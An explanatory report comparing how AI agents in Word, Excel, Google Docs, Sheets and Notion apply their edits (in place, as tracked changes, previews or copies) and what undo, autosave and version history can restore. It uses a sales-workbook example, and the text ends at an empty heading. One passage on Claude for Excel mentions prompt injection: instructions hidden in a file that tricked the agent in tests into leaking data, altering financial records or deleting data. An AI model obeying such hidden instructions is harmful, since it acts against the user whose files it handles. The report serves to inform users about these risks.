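# Editing in place or saving a copy: how AI document and spreadsheet agents change users' files

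## What choice does an agent make when it changes a file?

A document or spreadsheet agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) with tools that let it change a file. The user types a request in ordinary words, and the agent turns it into operations such as rewriting a paragraph, deleting a column or putting a formula in certain cells. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT all do this. The agent can answer a question about a file without changing it. When the user asks for a change, the agent produces new content, which can go into the user's own file or another one, and can take effect at once or wait for approval.

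Some agents use the application's own editing commands. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, a help page current in late 2026, Copilot writes a step-by-step plan, carries it out in the open workbook with Excel's tables, charts and formulas, and then checks whether the result matches the request. The user can watch the cells change and press a Stop button. Other agents write a program to make the change. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can write Python code and run it on the files its session can reach, but cautions that its first attempt may use a method that doesn't match the user's intent. Microsoft has announced that Copilot can now run Python inside Excel too, so the editing method does not determine where the result ends up.

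Vendors update these products monthly and don't date most of their help pages. The product descriptions below apply to 2026 unless another date is given.

### Four places a change can go

In an in-place edit, the agent changes the user's existing file directly, and the change takes effect at once. Copilot in Excel does this by default. While it works, Excel highlights the altered cells and puts a green marker on the tabs of altered sheets, but these cues disappear when Copilot's turn ends. Someone who opens the workbook later can't tell from the grid which values are new. In late 2026 Microsoft warned that once the user saves Copilot's changes, everyone with access to the file can see them, including people in a co-authoring session, where several people or programs edit one file at the same time. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* recommends asking Copilot for a summary of what it changed,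 but a user needs some reason to ask.

An agent can save its edits inside the file as tracked changes, which are insertions, deletions or format changes that stay pending until someone accepts or rejects them. Google Docs calls them suggestions. Anthropic's add-in for Word has a mode for this. As Anthropic described it in late 2026, the original text stays visible as a deletion and the new text appears as an insertion. Word strikes through deletions and underlines insertions, with a different colour for each author, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*. The file now holds extra material, which co-authors can see, but the old wording is still on the page.

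An agent can show a **preview** of a change and leave the file's content unchanged until the user confirms it. Gemini in Google Sheets shows what Google calls an "Action preview card" with the details of the proposed action, and it changes the cells only after the user clicks Apply. The change is then an in-place edit like any other.

A plan shows the user less than a preview does. Copilot has a plan mode, and according to Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*, Gemini shows a plan to review before it builds or edits a whole spreadsheet. Both list the steps the agent intends to take, but neither guarantees that the user sees the resulting cells, which can be wrong even when the plan is sensible.

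Gemini in Google Docs combines features of a suggestion and a preview. According to Google, the user reviews its suggested changes and clicks "Accept all" or "Reject all", much as they would with tracked changes. But Google (2026) announced in April that only the person who asked for the edits can see them until that person approves them. A co-author who opens the document before then sees only the old text.

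An agent can leave the original unchanged and save its work as a separate copy with its own name or location. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (September 2025) describes a design in which the user uploads a file, Claude writes and runs code in a private computer environment, and the user downloads the finished file or saves it to Google Drive. OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis* describes a similar process for tables. The user uploads a table, asks for changes, and downloads the result as a CSV file, a text format that holds values but no formulas or formatting.

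### Two meanings of "new version"

When an agent reports that it has saved a new version of a budget, it may have overwritten the original file or saved a separate copy. The user can't tell from the report whether the file with the old name still contains the original budget, which is what they most need to know.

On one reading, the agent has edited the budget in place, and the platform has kept the earlier state in the file's version history, a list of saved versions that a user can view or restore. In Microsoft 365, the user clicks the file's title, opens an earlier version in a separate window and presses Restore, as Microsoft's *View previous versions of Office files* describes. A saved version is part of the same file and has no name of its own. A colleague who opens the budget from a link in an old email therefore gets the latest content, and has to open the version history to see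 the earlier state.

On the other reading, the agent has made a copy. The old content keeps the old name, and the new content is in a separate file. The colleague with the old link still opens the old budget, and formulas in other workbooks that refer to the original file still use the old numbers.

So the same phrase can describe an original that the agent has overwritten and an original that it never touched.

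### How autosave ended "close without saving"

Before autosave, an open file in effect had two versions. The disk held the last saved version, and the computer's memory held one with everything the user had done since. Users could discard the version in memory by closing the window and answering "No" when asked whether to save. People relied on this without thinking of it as a safeguard. They tried things out in the real file because the copy on disk stayed the same until they saved.

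Autosave saves changes continuously without a user command. Microsoft's AutoSave does this every few seconds and is on by default for files in OneDrive and SharePoint, the company's cloud storage services, according to Microsoft's *What is AutoSave?*. An edit therefore persists even if nobody chooses to keep it. However, not every save is recorded in the file's version history. Microsoft adds a version when the user makes the first changes of a session, and after that only about every ten minutes.

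Microsoft's *What you should know about AutoSave*, a page for administrators last updated in June 2019, describes two habits that cause problems when AutoSave is on. In the first, someone opens a budget, forecasts the effect of market changes on it and plans to close the file without saving, but AutoSave has already saved the hypothetical numbers. In the second, an employee edits last quarter's earnings report into this quarter's and only then makes a copy under a new name, so the changes are in both files and last quarter's report is wrong. The page recommends turning AutoSave off for the first kind of work and making the copy before editing for the second. If someone forgets, they can use version history to restore the original.

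Microsoft gives almost the same advice for agents, telling users to turn off autosave if they want to experiment with Copilot's changes without keeping them. Users can then discard the agent's work the old way, by closing the file and answering "No" when asked whether to save. But they have to know beforehand that they are experimenting.

A file stored only on a laptop can still be closed without saving, because AutoSave does not run on it, but it has no Microsoft 365 version history. Moving the file to the cloud adds version history but, with AutoSave on, removes the option to close without saving.

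The undo stack, which is separate from version history, is the list of recent actions that an application can reverse one by one during a session, starting from the latest, usually with Ctrl+Z. It suits a mistake that the user spots straight away. Gemini's own Undo button in Google Sheets is available for even less time, since Google notes that it works only until the user makes further changes.

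### The sales workbook

For example, a quarterly sales workbook might have 4,000 rows, one for each order. Three people co-author it, and its totals feed a second workbook that management reads. One of them asks an agent to "tidy the regions and remove duplicates" but does not say whether the original must be kept.

Tidying the regions probably means changing "NW", "N. West" and "North-West" to "North West". This is harmless in itself, but it affects the next step, because rows that differed only in the spelling of the region are now identical. The agent can't tell from the request whether two such rows are one order entered twice or correct records of a customer ordering the same product twice on the same day.

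Excel's built-in command for removing duplicates keeps the first occurrence of a value and deletes the others, according to Microsoft's *Filter for unique values or remove duplicate values*. It does not move anything outside the selected range, according to Microsoft's *Filter for or remove duplicate values*. If the co-authors keep their comments in a column that the agent left out of the range, the orders move up but the comments don't, so from the first deletion down, the comments are beside the wrong orders.

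Suppose the agent gets the range right and deletes 120 rows, but 15 of them were real repeat orders. The workbook looks better than before, but its totals are too low by the value of those 15 orders, and no cell shows an error. This is a silent error, meaning damage that gives no warning and leaves the document looking normal. What happens next depends on where the agent saved its changes.

| Where the changes go | The sales workbook afterwards | The other two co-authors | The second workbook |
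|---|---|---|---|
| Live file | 3,880 rows and clean region names; the 4,000-row state is in the history, if anywhere | See the new state within seconds and carry on from it | Picks up the low totals when its links next refresh |
| Tracked changes | All 4,000 rows, with 120 proposed deletions and the new region names pending | See the proposals and can object | Keeps the old totals until someone accepts the deletions |
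| Preview | 4,000 rows until the user confirms, 3,880 after | See nothing until the user confirms | Keeps the old totals until the user confirms |
| Copy | 4,000 rows; a separate file has 3,880 | See nothing unless the user shares the copy | Goes on reading the original |

An agent can only partly reproduce tracked changes in a spreadsheet. Word can keep a deleted sentence on the page with a line through it until the user accepts or rejects the deletion, but Excel has no equivalent for a deleted row. The agent would have to flag the row some other way, for instance with an extra column that reads "duplicate of row 212", and leave the deletion to the user.

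How much the preview helps depends on how detailed it is. A card that describes the change only as removing duplicate rows from the table restates the user's request, and most people would approve it. A list of the 120 rows would give them a chance to spot the repeat orders.

The copy can also hold the old data while the working file gets the edit. Because the command deletes data permanently, Microsoft advises anyone who uses it by hand to copy the original cells to another sheet or workbook first. Claude's file-creation feature instead puts the edit in the new file. Both approaches preserve the 4,000 rows, but the management workbook reads the damaged totals only under Microsoft's approach.

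The instruction "tidy the regions and remove duplicates" doesn't specify which of these outcomes the user expects, and users want different things. Bhamji (2025) complained in *Does Microsoft copilot actual edit excel sheets*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that Copilot kept creating a new file when he wanted it to adjust the one he had. Microsoft promotes in-place editing partly for this reason, promising in *Welcome to Copilot in Word* reviewable changes in the original file "instead of creating extra copies". By contrast, in late 2026 Anthropic advised users of its Excel add-in to start with a trusted copy of the workbook before asking Claude to make extensive edits.

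In its May 2026 FAQ for Copilot in Excel, Microsoft recommended working on a copy of any critical or sensitive workbook, even though users could roll back changes. By late 2026, Microsoft had removed that recommendation from the FAQ and told users they could reverse changes with undo or by returning to a prior version.

Users then have to rely on the platform's saved history, rather than a separate copy, to recover the earlier version. The question for the rest of this report is whether that history makes it acceptable for an agent to edit in place unless the user has told it otherwise. Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of a file without unwanted changes* treats edits that people make by accident as easy to revert. In the sales workbook, though, somebody first has to notice that 15 orders are missing. By then the other two co-authors may have added a week of new orders, and restoring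 the old 4,000 rows would remove them from the current file.

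## What does Microsoft Copilot do to an open Word or Excel file?

Copilot edits the open file in place unless the user picks another mode. Microsoft made this the default in Word and Excel in spring 2026. Before autumn 2025, Copilot mostly answered questions in a pane beside the document, and users carried out its suggestions by hand.

### From suggestions to edits

Microsoft introduced the editing agent as Agent Mode on 29 September 2025. According to Microsoft's launch post, *Vibe working* (2025), it worked at first only in the web versions of Excel and Word, and only for members of Frontier, the company's early-access programme. Users had to choose it from Copilot's Tools menu. In a business, an administrator also had to enable Frontier features, according to Microsoft's *Agent Mode available in Excel Labs add-in (Frontier preview)* (2025).

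Microsoft delayed the general release for Word twice, from September to October and then to 17 November 2025, with completion due in early January 2026. cloudscout.one's *Use Microsoft Copilot in Word to create, edit, and transform content* (2025) reproduces the successive versions of Microsoft's notice. In late September Microsoft reworded it to say that Agent Mode makes changes directly on the page, but kept an older sentence saying that users could "review and approve any changes". Users can approve these changes only after they are already in the document. Microsoft now tells Word users to review what Copilot generates and then keep it, discard it or refine it with another prompt.

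Microsoft's roadmap entry *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026), published on 25 February, listed a March release date and an option for users to turn direct editing off. By 22 April, according to Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), direct editing was the default in all three applications for customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot or Premium subscription. Personal and Family subscribers could also use it.

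These dates mark the start of a release, and a given user's Word may have changed much later. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Agent Mode in Word for Enhanced document editing* (2025) gives November 2025 as the general release date, but Microsoft did not mark the entry as launched until July 2026.

Microsoft says it made the change because earlier models could not operate the applications well enough, whereas newer ones handle multi-step edits more reliably. It had also concluded that Copilot was most valuable when it did the work instead of suggesting steps. In April Microsoft reported that, over the previous month, Excel users had tried Copilot 67% more often per week and the thumbs-up rate had risen by 65%. The increases in Word were 52% and 21%. People evidently like an agent that edits, but these numbers are weak evidence that the edits are right, because a user who hasn't noticed the 15 missing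 orders in the sales workbook would also click thumbs-up. Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, an independent account of the change, called "reliable" an overstatement and suggested "more reliable". Microsoft made direct editing the default before it had finished making changes easier to preview, which it listed among its next tasks.

Microsoft has dropped the name Agent Mode. Its *Get started editing with Copilot in Office* explains that the feature is now part of the regular Copilot experience. Word's help pages call it "Edit with Copilot", and the menu option is "Allow editing". Someone who decided against Agent Mode in 2025 might not recognise it under either label.

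### One request in Excel

One sample prompt in Microsoft's launch post is a request for a full, visual analysis of a sales data set. A user might type it into the Copilot pane of an open workbook.

In edit mode, Copilot changes the workbook without waiting for the user to approve its plan. It chooses formulas, adds sheets and builds charts while the pane shows its reasoning. The user can press Stop, though Microsoft describes this as a way to stop or pause the work, not to reverse steps already taken. Microsoft notes that Copilot edits only when Excel's calculation setting is Automatic, so totals that depend on a changed cell also change.

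At launch, Microsoft described the self-check that follows as a loop in which the agent evaluates the result, fixes any problems and repeats until it has verified the outcome. But Copilot can only check the workbook against its own understanding of the request. If it took "remove duplicates" to include genuine repeat orders, it would delete them, find no duplicates left and conclude that it had finished. In September 2025, Microsoft measured Agent Mode's accuracy at 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, a collection of spreadsheet tasks, so an outcome that Copilot had "verified" could still be wrong. Newer models have probably improved on that score.

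Last, Copilot writes a summary in the pane. In Microsoft's example, the summary covers the insights Copilot gathered and the validation steps it took, rather than listing the changed cells. To find out what changed, users can ask Copilot about the workbook's change history, including who made an edit and when.

### Edit, plan and chat

Copilot in Excel has three modes and opens in edit mode.

| Mode in Excel | What happens to the workbook | Where it runs in late 2026 |
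|---|---|---|
| Edit ("Allow editing") | Copilot changes it while carrying out the request | Windows, Mac and web; rolling out to iPad and iPhone |
| Plan | Stays as it is until the user confirms the plan | Windows, Mac, web and iPad |
| Chat only | Stays as it is | All of these, plus Android |

Plan mode is the newest of the three. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft gives Excel Copilot plan previews and Python powers* (2026) reported its launch on 1 May, after direct editing had become the default. Plan mode suits jobs such as merging several sheets, where the user may want to object to the method before Copilot starts.

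Word's Copilot pane also opens with editing on, and users can switch to "Chat only". On the iPhone, Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Edit Your Word Documents Directly on iPhone* found that tapping a small cross turned editing off, but users could turn it back on only by closing and reopening the document. If so, iPhone users who want only chat have to turn editing off each time they open a document.

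Administrators have less control over editing than users do. Microsoft said in its May 2026 FAQ that administrators could not turn off editing in Excel separately from Copilot Chat. A finance department that wants Copilot to answer questions about its workbooks but never edit them therefore has to rely on each employee to choose the right mode. An unintended exception is that Copilot in Excel does not work on Windows or Mac with SharePoint sites that require users to check files out before editing them, although Microsoft says it still works on the web.

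### Reversible edits and the advice to use a copy

Microsoft has described the risk differently for Word and Excel. In its February 2026 roadmap entry for Word, it called all of Copilot's changes "fully reviewable and reversible". In its May 2026 FAQ for Excel, it warned that changes "are saved automatically" and recommended making a copy of critical or sensitive workbooks.

The two messages concern different applications, but both could be true of the same file. "Reversible" means only that there is some way to undo the changes, and Microsoft evidently did not want users to depend on that for their most important workbooks.

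By late 2026, Microsoft had removed the warning about automatic saving from the FAQ, along with the advice to use a copy. A change in Copilot's requirements explains the first deletion. According to an older edition, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Excel*, Copilot worked only in workbooks stored in OneDrive or SharePoint with AutoSave turned on, so every edit was saved automatically. Copilot now runs with AutoSave on or off, and the current FAQ refers to what happens "when you save Copilot changes", which fits a workbook with AutoSave off. The old warning still applies when AutoSave is on.

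Saving a copy is still as useful as before. Microsoft may have decided that undo and saved versions are enough, but the FAQ gives no reason. The FAQ still advises against using Copilot for decisions in areas such as finance, law and medicine, and Microsoft still urges care with sensitive or shared workbooks.

According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, the editing feature works only in the open document and cannot create new files. Anyone who wants a copy therefore has to make it before typing the request.

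### Track Changes and comments in Word

Copilot in Word records its edits as tracked changes if Track Changes is on in the document when the user makes a request. Otherwise, it edits the text directly. A colleague may have last changed that setting weeks earlier.

Microsoft's pages conflict on whether Copilot can turn on change tracking. Its support page for Edit with Copilot, still online in September 2026, says it can't. But on 8 April Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* that it could, at first only for early-access users of Word for Windows. On 8 June Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the general release for Windows and Mac would run from early June to early July.

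The dated announcements are a better guide than the support page, which is undated and still describes Edit with Copilot itself as rolling out, so it is probably out of date. Since July 2026, a desktop user with the right licence should be able to ask Copilot to turn on Track Changes and tighten a section. The June notice did not include Word for the web or phones, where the old limit may still apply. Microsoft did not mention accepting or rejecting tracked changes in either announcement, and the support page also rules this out.

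Copilot probably doesn't track every change unless asked, even though both announcements describe changes as "visible by default". Hendrich presents turning on Track Changes from Copilot as a separate new convenience, and her sample prompt begins by asking for it. A user who needs a record of the edits is safer asking for it too.

Comments are at more risk than text. Microsoft warns on its support page that when Copilot edits a paragraph with a comment attached, the comment may disappear. Suppose a lawyer has attached the comment "client has not agreed this figure" to a contract clause, and a colleague asks Copilot to shorten the clause. The lawyer's comment could be lost even if the new clause is good. In June, Microsoft announced that Copilot could create, read, answer and manage comments, and that it preserved "collaboration history". This supersedes the support page's statement that Copilot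 cannot add comments, and Microsoft may also have fixed the deletions. But it did not explicitly withdraw the warning, and its intended users include legal and compliance staff, for whom a lost comment could matter more than a clumsy sentence. Until Microsoft withdraws the warning, it makes sense to check the comments after an edit.

### The preview in shared documents

Copilot in Word waits for the user's approval before editing in one case, when it uses Work IQ in a shared document. Work IQ is Microsoft's layer for drawing on a user's emails, files, meetings and other organisational data. Microsoft says that in this case Copilot always previews its suggested changes in the chat pane and applies them only after the user has reviewed and confirmed them.

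The preview is meant to prevent leaks. If someone asks Copilot to update a project report from recent emails, it might include a salary or an unannounced redundancy, and a direct edit would show that to every co-author. Undo would restore the report, but co-authors may already have read the information. The preview also lets the user catch ordinary mistakes, although Microsoft does not give that as the reason for it.

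The rule's scope is less clear. In its newer introduction to Copilot in Word, Microsoft promises the preview for shared documents without mentioning Work IQ, and Office Watch describes the iPhone version the same way. Microsoft may have widened the rule or only simplified the wording. The difference may be small for business users, because Microsoft says that Copilot uses Work IQ when it creates or refines content in Word. Under the narrower wording, people whose licence does not include Work IQ can't be sure of a preview.

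Microsoft does not describe an equivalent for Excel. The sales workbook has three co-authors and autosave turned on, so the deletions would reach the other two co-authors without a confirmation step.

### Agents that work from chat

Microsoft also has Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents that work outside the open document, in Copilot's chat app, and mainly produce new files. Microsoft (2025) scheduled them for general release in February 2026. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents* calls them "creation agents" that can use existing files as reference material. The user can ask for broad revisions of the generated file in chat, but has to open it in Word or Excel for detailed editing. Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft Word Copilot Agent* likewise describes Edit with Copilot as the tool for existing documents and the Word Agent as the tool for new ones.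 Someone who gives the Word Agent last year's policy and asks for an updated one will probably get a second document.

It is less clear whether Copilot Cowork edits files in place or saves copies. It carries out longer tasks across Microsoft 365, such as collecting figures from several files, writing a report and emailing it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* states that it saves the files it creates to the user's OneDrive and SharePoint workspace, and that it cannot access files stored on the user's device or delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint.

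Copilot can edit existing documents as well as create new ones. Microsoft's *Application card* lists editing among Cowork's file operations, and in the early-access documentation Microsoft offered to "edit and refine existing documents" that users share in the conversation. Neither statement specifies whether the edits replace the original or go into a new file. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes an input folder for the user's files and a separate output folder for files Cowork creates, which suggests a new file. But an agent that cannot delete a file might still be able to overwrite it.

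Users can't rely on Cowork's approval prompts to protect an original file. Microsoft says Cowork asks before sensitive actions, but its examples are sending an email and posting in Teams, and they don't include saving over a document. Users can also turn off the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation, or schedule Cowork to run unattended. With an important document, it is safer to tell Cowork whether to change the original, and then check both the original and the output folder.

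## What do Gemini, Claude and other agents do to a user's file?

Most of these agents also edit in place, at least in spreadsheets. The clearest exception is Gemini in Google Docs, where changes appear as suggestions until the user accepts them. Elsewhere, users who want a plan, suggestions or a copy often have to ask before the agent starts.

### Gemini in Google Docs

According to Google's help page *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* (current in June 2026), the user can accept Gemini's suggestions one at a time or all at once.

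Gemini's suggestions in Google Docs have been private since the feature began rolling out in March 2026. 9to5Google's *Google Docs upgrades now let you co-edit with Gemini* quotes Google as promising that the edits "remain private until you approve them". Other editors don't have to see half-finished text, but they also can't object to an edit before the user approves it, as they could with an ordinary suggestion. If a colleague asks Gemini to shorten a contract clause, the lawyer working on the same document sees the new clause only after it has replaced the old one.

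In July Google (2026) extended the design to comments. A user can ask Gemini to rewrite an introduction to address a reviewer's feedback, and Gemini again presents its changes as suggested edits for the user to review and approve. Google did not repeat the promise of privacy in that announcement, but it probably still applies because the review step is the same.

The suggestions are available only on desktop and in English. Some users have an older side panel, which still had an Insert button for generated text in April 2026, according to Google. In both interfaces, Gemini's text enters the document only after the user clicks something.

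### Gemini in Google Sheets

In Sheets, Google has steadily widened what a single click can approve.

The preview card dates from May 2025, when Google (2025) announced that Gemini could create dropdown lists, pivot tables and filters, sort data and apply conditional formatting. Gemini worked on one table at a time, and none of these actions deleted a row or replaced a value, so approving a bad edit did little harm.

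In October, Google (2025) gave Gemini the ability to delete rows and columns, fill ranges, find and replace text, and carry out several actions from one prompt. In one of Google's examples, Gemini deletes the rows of inactive sales reps, highlights in green the reps above 120% of their quota, and adds a column for notes. Google did not describe how the preview works for such a request. If one card covers all three actions, a user who wants the highlighting also has to accept the deletions.

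In April 2026 Google (2026) announced that Gemini could build or edit whole spreadsheets, including budgets and models, once the user had approved its plan. The feature was at first available only in the US and in English.

In July 2026, Gemini's older, named actions still needed the user's confirmation before changing existing cells. Google's help for Workspace Experiments, an opt-in programme for new features, still described the card and the Apply button, and listed deleting rows and replacing text among the actions that use them. Larger jobs probably don't need confirmation for each edit. Google describes the user approving a plan and Gemini then carrying it out, and doesn't mention a second confirmation when Gemini reaches cells that already hold data. In the sales workbook, a user could approve a plan to standardise the regions and remove duplicates, and have no chance to notice the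 missing orders until the sheet was finished. Google reported that Gemini succeeded on 70.48% of SpreadsheetBench tasks, so it failed nearly three in ten.

When the user inserts a chart, however, Gemini adds a new tab with the chart and its data, and leaves the original table unchanged. The chart does not update when that table later changes, so if the co-authors add another week of orders, it still shows the old totals.

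To use Gemini on an Excel file, the user first has to choose "Save as Google Sheets", which creates a converted copy and leaves the original unchanged. This protects the original from Gemini's edits without the user having to ask for a copy, but colleagues with the old link keep working in the Excel file.

### Claude in Excel

Anthropic's add-in for Excel edits the open workbook directly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, a help article current in June 2026, Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds explanatory comments. The highlights would show a changed growth rate or the new region names in the sales workbook, but not that workbook's 120 deleted rows, which would leave no cells to highlight.

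Claude's optional session log deals with deletions better. When the user turns it on, Claude adds a sheet called "Claude Log" to the workbook and records its actions there after each request. But Claude writes the log itself, so the log leaves out mistakes Claude didn't notice. For example, Claude might record that it removed 120 duplicates, but not that 15 of them were real orders. According to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*, Excel also keeps a change history for up to 365 days, including Copilot's edits. The history can miss edits made with features that Excel doesn't track, and it is unclear how it labels Claude's edits.

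Claude also warns the user before it overwrites existing data. This should catch the common accident of an agent building a new table on top of an old one. Anthropic does not specify whether deleting rows counts as overwriting.

Claude requires separate confirmation for risky operations. In June, Anthropic listed the Excel functions that triggered it, mostly ones that fetch outside data, run code or reach other files. The main worry is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file trick the agent into acting against the user. Anthropic's tests found that such instructions could sometimes make Claude leak information, alter financial records or delete data. Removing duplicates, an ordinary user request, was not on the list, so it might go ahead without confirmation.

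By late 2026, Anthropic no longer mentioned the highlighting or the log in its main documentation for the add-in. The highlighting has probably survived, because Anthropic still advertised it in November, but it is unclear whether the log has. In the same documentation, Anthropic advises users to start from a trusted copy before wide edits. It did not give this advice in the June article, where it relied on careful review and Excel's undo. These are separate pages, so the difference may not be a deliberate change of policy.

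### Claude in Word

Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, current in July 2026, describes tracked changes as a mode the user enters, which implies that Claude can also edit without tracking. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the add-in starts in this mode, so anyone who needs a record of the edits should check first.

Claude can also work through a document's comments one by one, editing the passage each comment refers to and replying in the thread to say what it did. The colleague who wrote the comment can read this explanation next to the new text even if the edit isn't tracked.

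An edit in one application can affect files in another. Claude's add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook share a conversation, and Anthropic advertises that when the user changes one thing, the other open files are updated to match. Someone who asks for a new figure in a Word report may have to check an open workbook as well.

### Is anything saved before the user agrees?

Anthropic claims on its marketing page *Claude for Microsoft 365*, current in November 2026, that "Nothing goes out or gets saved until you say so."

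This is true for email, because Claude's drafts and calendar invitations open in Outlook's own form and are not sent until the user clicks Send. It is also true for a workbook stored on a laptop and for any file with AutoSave off.

With AutoSave on, the claim is almost certainly false, since neither Microsoft nor Anthropic describes an exception for edits by an add-in. Suppose someone has the sales workbook open from OneDrive and asks Claude to add a forecast column. The new column overwrites nothing, so Claude has no reason to give a warning. Within seconds, AutoSave saves the column to the file without anyone having agreed to it, and the other two co-authors can see it.

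Tracked changes in Word give the user somewhat more control. AutoSave saves them just as quickly, but the user still decides whether the new wording takes effect, which is probably the more important decision for a contract. This is still less than what is promised on the marketing page.

### ChatGPT in Excel and Google Sheets

OpenAI has add-ins for Excel and Google Sheets. They work in a sidebar and update the open spreadsheet directly, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, current in July 2026. One prompt OpenAI suggests is to standardise formatting, fix inconsistent labels and remove duplicates, which is almost the same as the request in the sales workbook.

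OpenAI suggests ways to make large edits safer, but users have to remember to use them. They can tell ChatGPT what to preserve, ask it to outline which tabs and ranges it will modify, and have it list what it changed. For important work, OpenAI tells users to duplicate the file first.

It is hard to tell how much ChatGPT changes without asking. In June, on a product page also titled *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT asks for permission before making changes and links its answers to the cells it updates. The help page has nothing about a permission request. Perhaps ChatGPT asks once per task, or only for some edits. Either would fit with OpenAI's warning on the product page that ChatGPT may accidentally change or delete data if a request is unclear. Either would also explain why OpenAI tells users, in the listing for the Google Sheets version, to "monitor changes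 closely to avoid unintended edits", which would be odd advice if they had already approved every edit in detail.

The advice to duplicate the file matters more in Google Sheets than in Excel. Google Sheets saves changes as they happen, so a user can't review ChatGPT's work before deciding whether to save it.

Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, can also edit an open Excel workbook through the add-in, and can combine this with code and files the user provides. But OpenAI notes that Codex may not control Excel directly for every spreadsheet request, and doesn't say what happens instead. Codex may write a file with code, in which case similar requests could sometimes change the open workbook and sometimes produce a separate file.

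### Notion's agent

Notion is a workspace application whose documents are pages and databases. Its agent edits them directly unless the user asks otherwise. In August, Notion's *Ask your agent to suggest edits* (2026) announced that agents could instead propose changes for the user to approve one by one. Notion recommends this for line-level work such as a grammar check.

In Notion's Plan Mode, as the company described it in April 2026, the agent asks questions, writes a page listing its steps and the pages it will edit, and changes nothing until the user approves. Notion recommends the mode for updates to many database rows and for ambiguous requests. The agent cannot turn it on by itself, and a user who doesn't realise that "remove duplicates" is ambiguous has no reason to do so.

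According to Notion, its agent in late 2026 asked for confirmation before sending a message from the user's Gmail account. Notion does not mention a similar step for editing a page, although the agent has the same permissions as the user and can change any page the user can.

If the user uploads an Excel or Word file, the agent produces a new file to download and leaves the original where it was. So the same agent edits a budget in place if it is a Notion database but makes a copy if it is an Excel workbook. The difference comes from where Notion stores the budget, not from how important the budget is.

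### Claude Cowork and files in a folder

Claude Cowork carries out longer tasks on files in folders that the user connects. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, current in late 2026, Claude delivers finished work to the session, where the user can preview and download it. It can also write to the user's local files through the desktop app. Anthropic does not specify which of these happens when someone asks Claude to update an existing workbook.

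Claude doesn't need Excel open to edit a workbook through code. A program typically reads the file, makes the changes and writes a complete new file, and this rewriting can itself cause damage. Whether the new file replaces the original or becomes a copy can depend on a filename in code that the user never reads. Excel's undo can't reverse these edits because they were made outside Excel.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude needs the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. As with Copilot Cowork, this requirement doesn't rule out overwriting, which Anthropic doesn't mention there. The protection also doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer by clicking and typing on the screen, where it can change files outside the connected folders too.

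How often Claude asks about other actions depends on the mode:

- In Manual mode, it pauses for the user's approval.
- In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions, and Claude continues unless the check blocks something.
- In Skip mode, Claude generally neither pauses nor has its actions checked.

Anthropic was making Auto the default on its individual and Team plans in late 2026, while most Enterprise users started in Manual. It says the automated check looks for dangers such as prompt injection and data leaks but can miss risky actions. The check is unlikely to block the deletion of 15 real orders, because that looks like what the user requested. Anthropic recommends Manual for work on sensitive files.

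Anthropic also recommends giving Claude a dedicated working folder and backing up important files. If the user puts only copies in that folder, the originals stay unchanged whichever filename Claude chooses, as long as Claude stays within the folder.

### The products compared

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all let an agent edit an open workbook directly, and all three have at some point told users to make a copy before important or extensive work. Gemini relies more on previews and suggestions, and Google's help for it contains no such advice. This suggests that the makers have regarded a copy as a substitute for approving edits beforehand.

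The dates below are those of the product descriptions. "Unknown" means that the maker's descriptions do not settle the point.

| Product and date | Where changes go by default | Confirmation before the change | Visible marking | Maker's advice on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Excel, late 2026 | Open workbook | None in edit mode; plan mode is optional | Highlighted cells and marked tabs until Copilot's turn ends; change history for up to 365 days | Copy critical or sensitive workbooks (May 2026); since removed |
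| Copilot in Word, September 2026 | Open document | Only a preview in shared documents, at least when Copilot uses Work IQ | Tracked changes if the setting is on; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini in Docs, June–July 2026 | Private suggestions in the document | Yes, singly or all at once | Suggestions until accepted; afterwards unknown | None |
| Gemini in Sheets, single actions, July 2026 | Open spreadsheet | Yes, a preview card with Apply | Unknown after Apply | None, but Excel files need a converted copy |
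| Gemini in Sheets, whole spreadsheets, April 2026 | Open spreadsheet | Plan only; confirmation of each edit unknown | Unknown | None |
| Claude for Excel, June–late 2026 | Open workbook | Before overwriting data and before risky operations | Highlighted cells and comments; optional log sheet in June, now unknown | Start from a trusted copy before wide edits |
| Claude for Word, July 2026 | Open document; whether tracked by default is unknown | Before risky operations | Tracked changes in that mode; replies to comments | None |
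| ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets, June–July 2026 | Open spreadsheet | Yes according to the product page; extent unknown | Links to updated cells in the sidebar | Duplicate the file first for important work |
| Notion's agent on Notion pages, April–late 2026 | Existing page or database | Only if the user turns on Plan Mode or asks for suggestions | Unknown for direct edits | None |
| Notion's agent on uploaded files, late 2026 | New file to download | Unknown | Unknown | None; the result is already a copy |
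| Claude Cowork, late 2026 | Unknown for existing files; either the connected folder or the session | Before permanent deletion; otherwise depends on the mode | Unknown | Use a dedicated folder and keep backups |

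## How much can undo, autosave and version history restore?

Undo, autosave and version history together can usually restore an entire cloud file to its state before the agent's edits. They are much worse at removing the agent's mistake while keeping the work people have done since. Undo can do this, but only for the person who ran the agent and only during that session. Autosave doesn't restore anything by itself, but it affects which earlier versions of the file the platform keeps.

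### The undo stack

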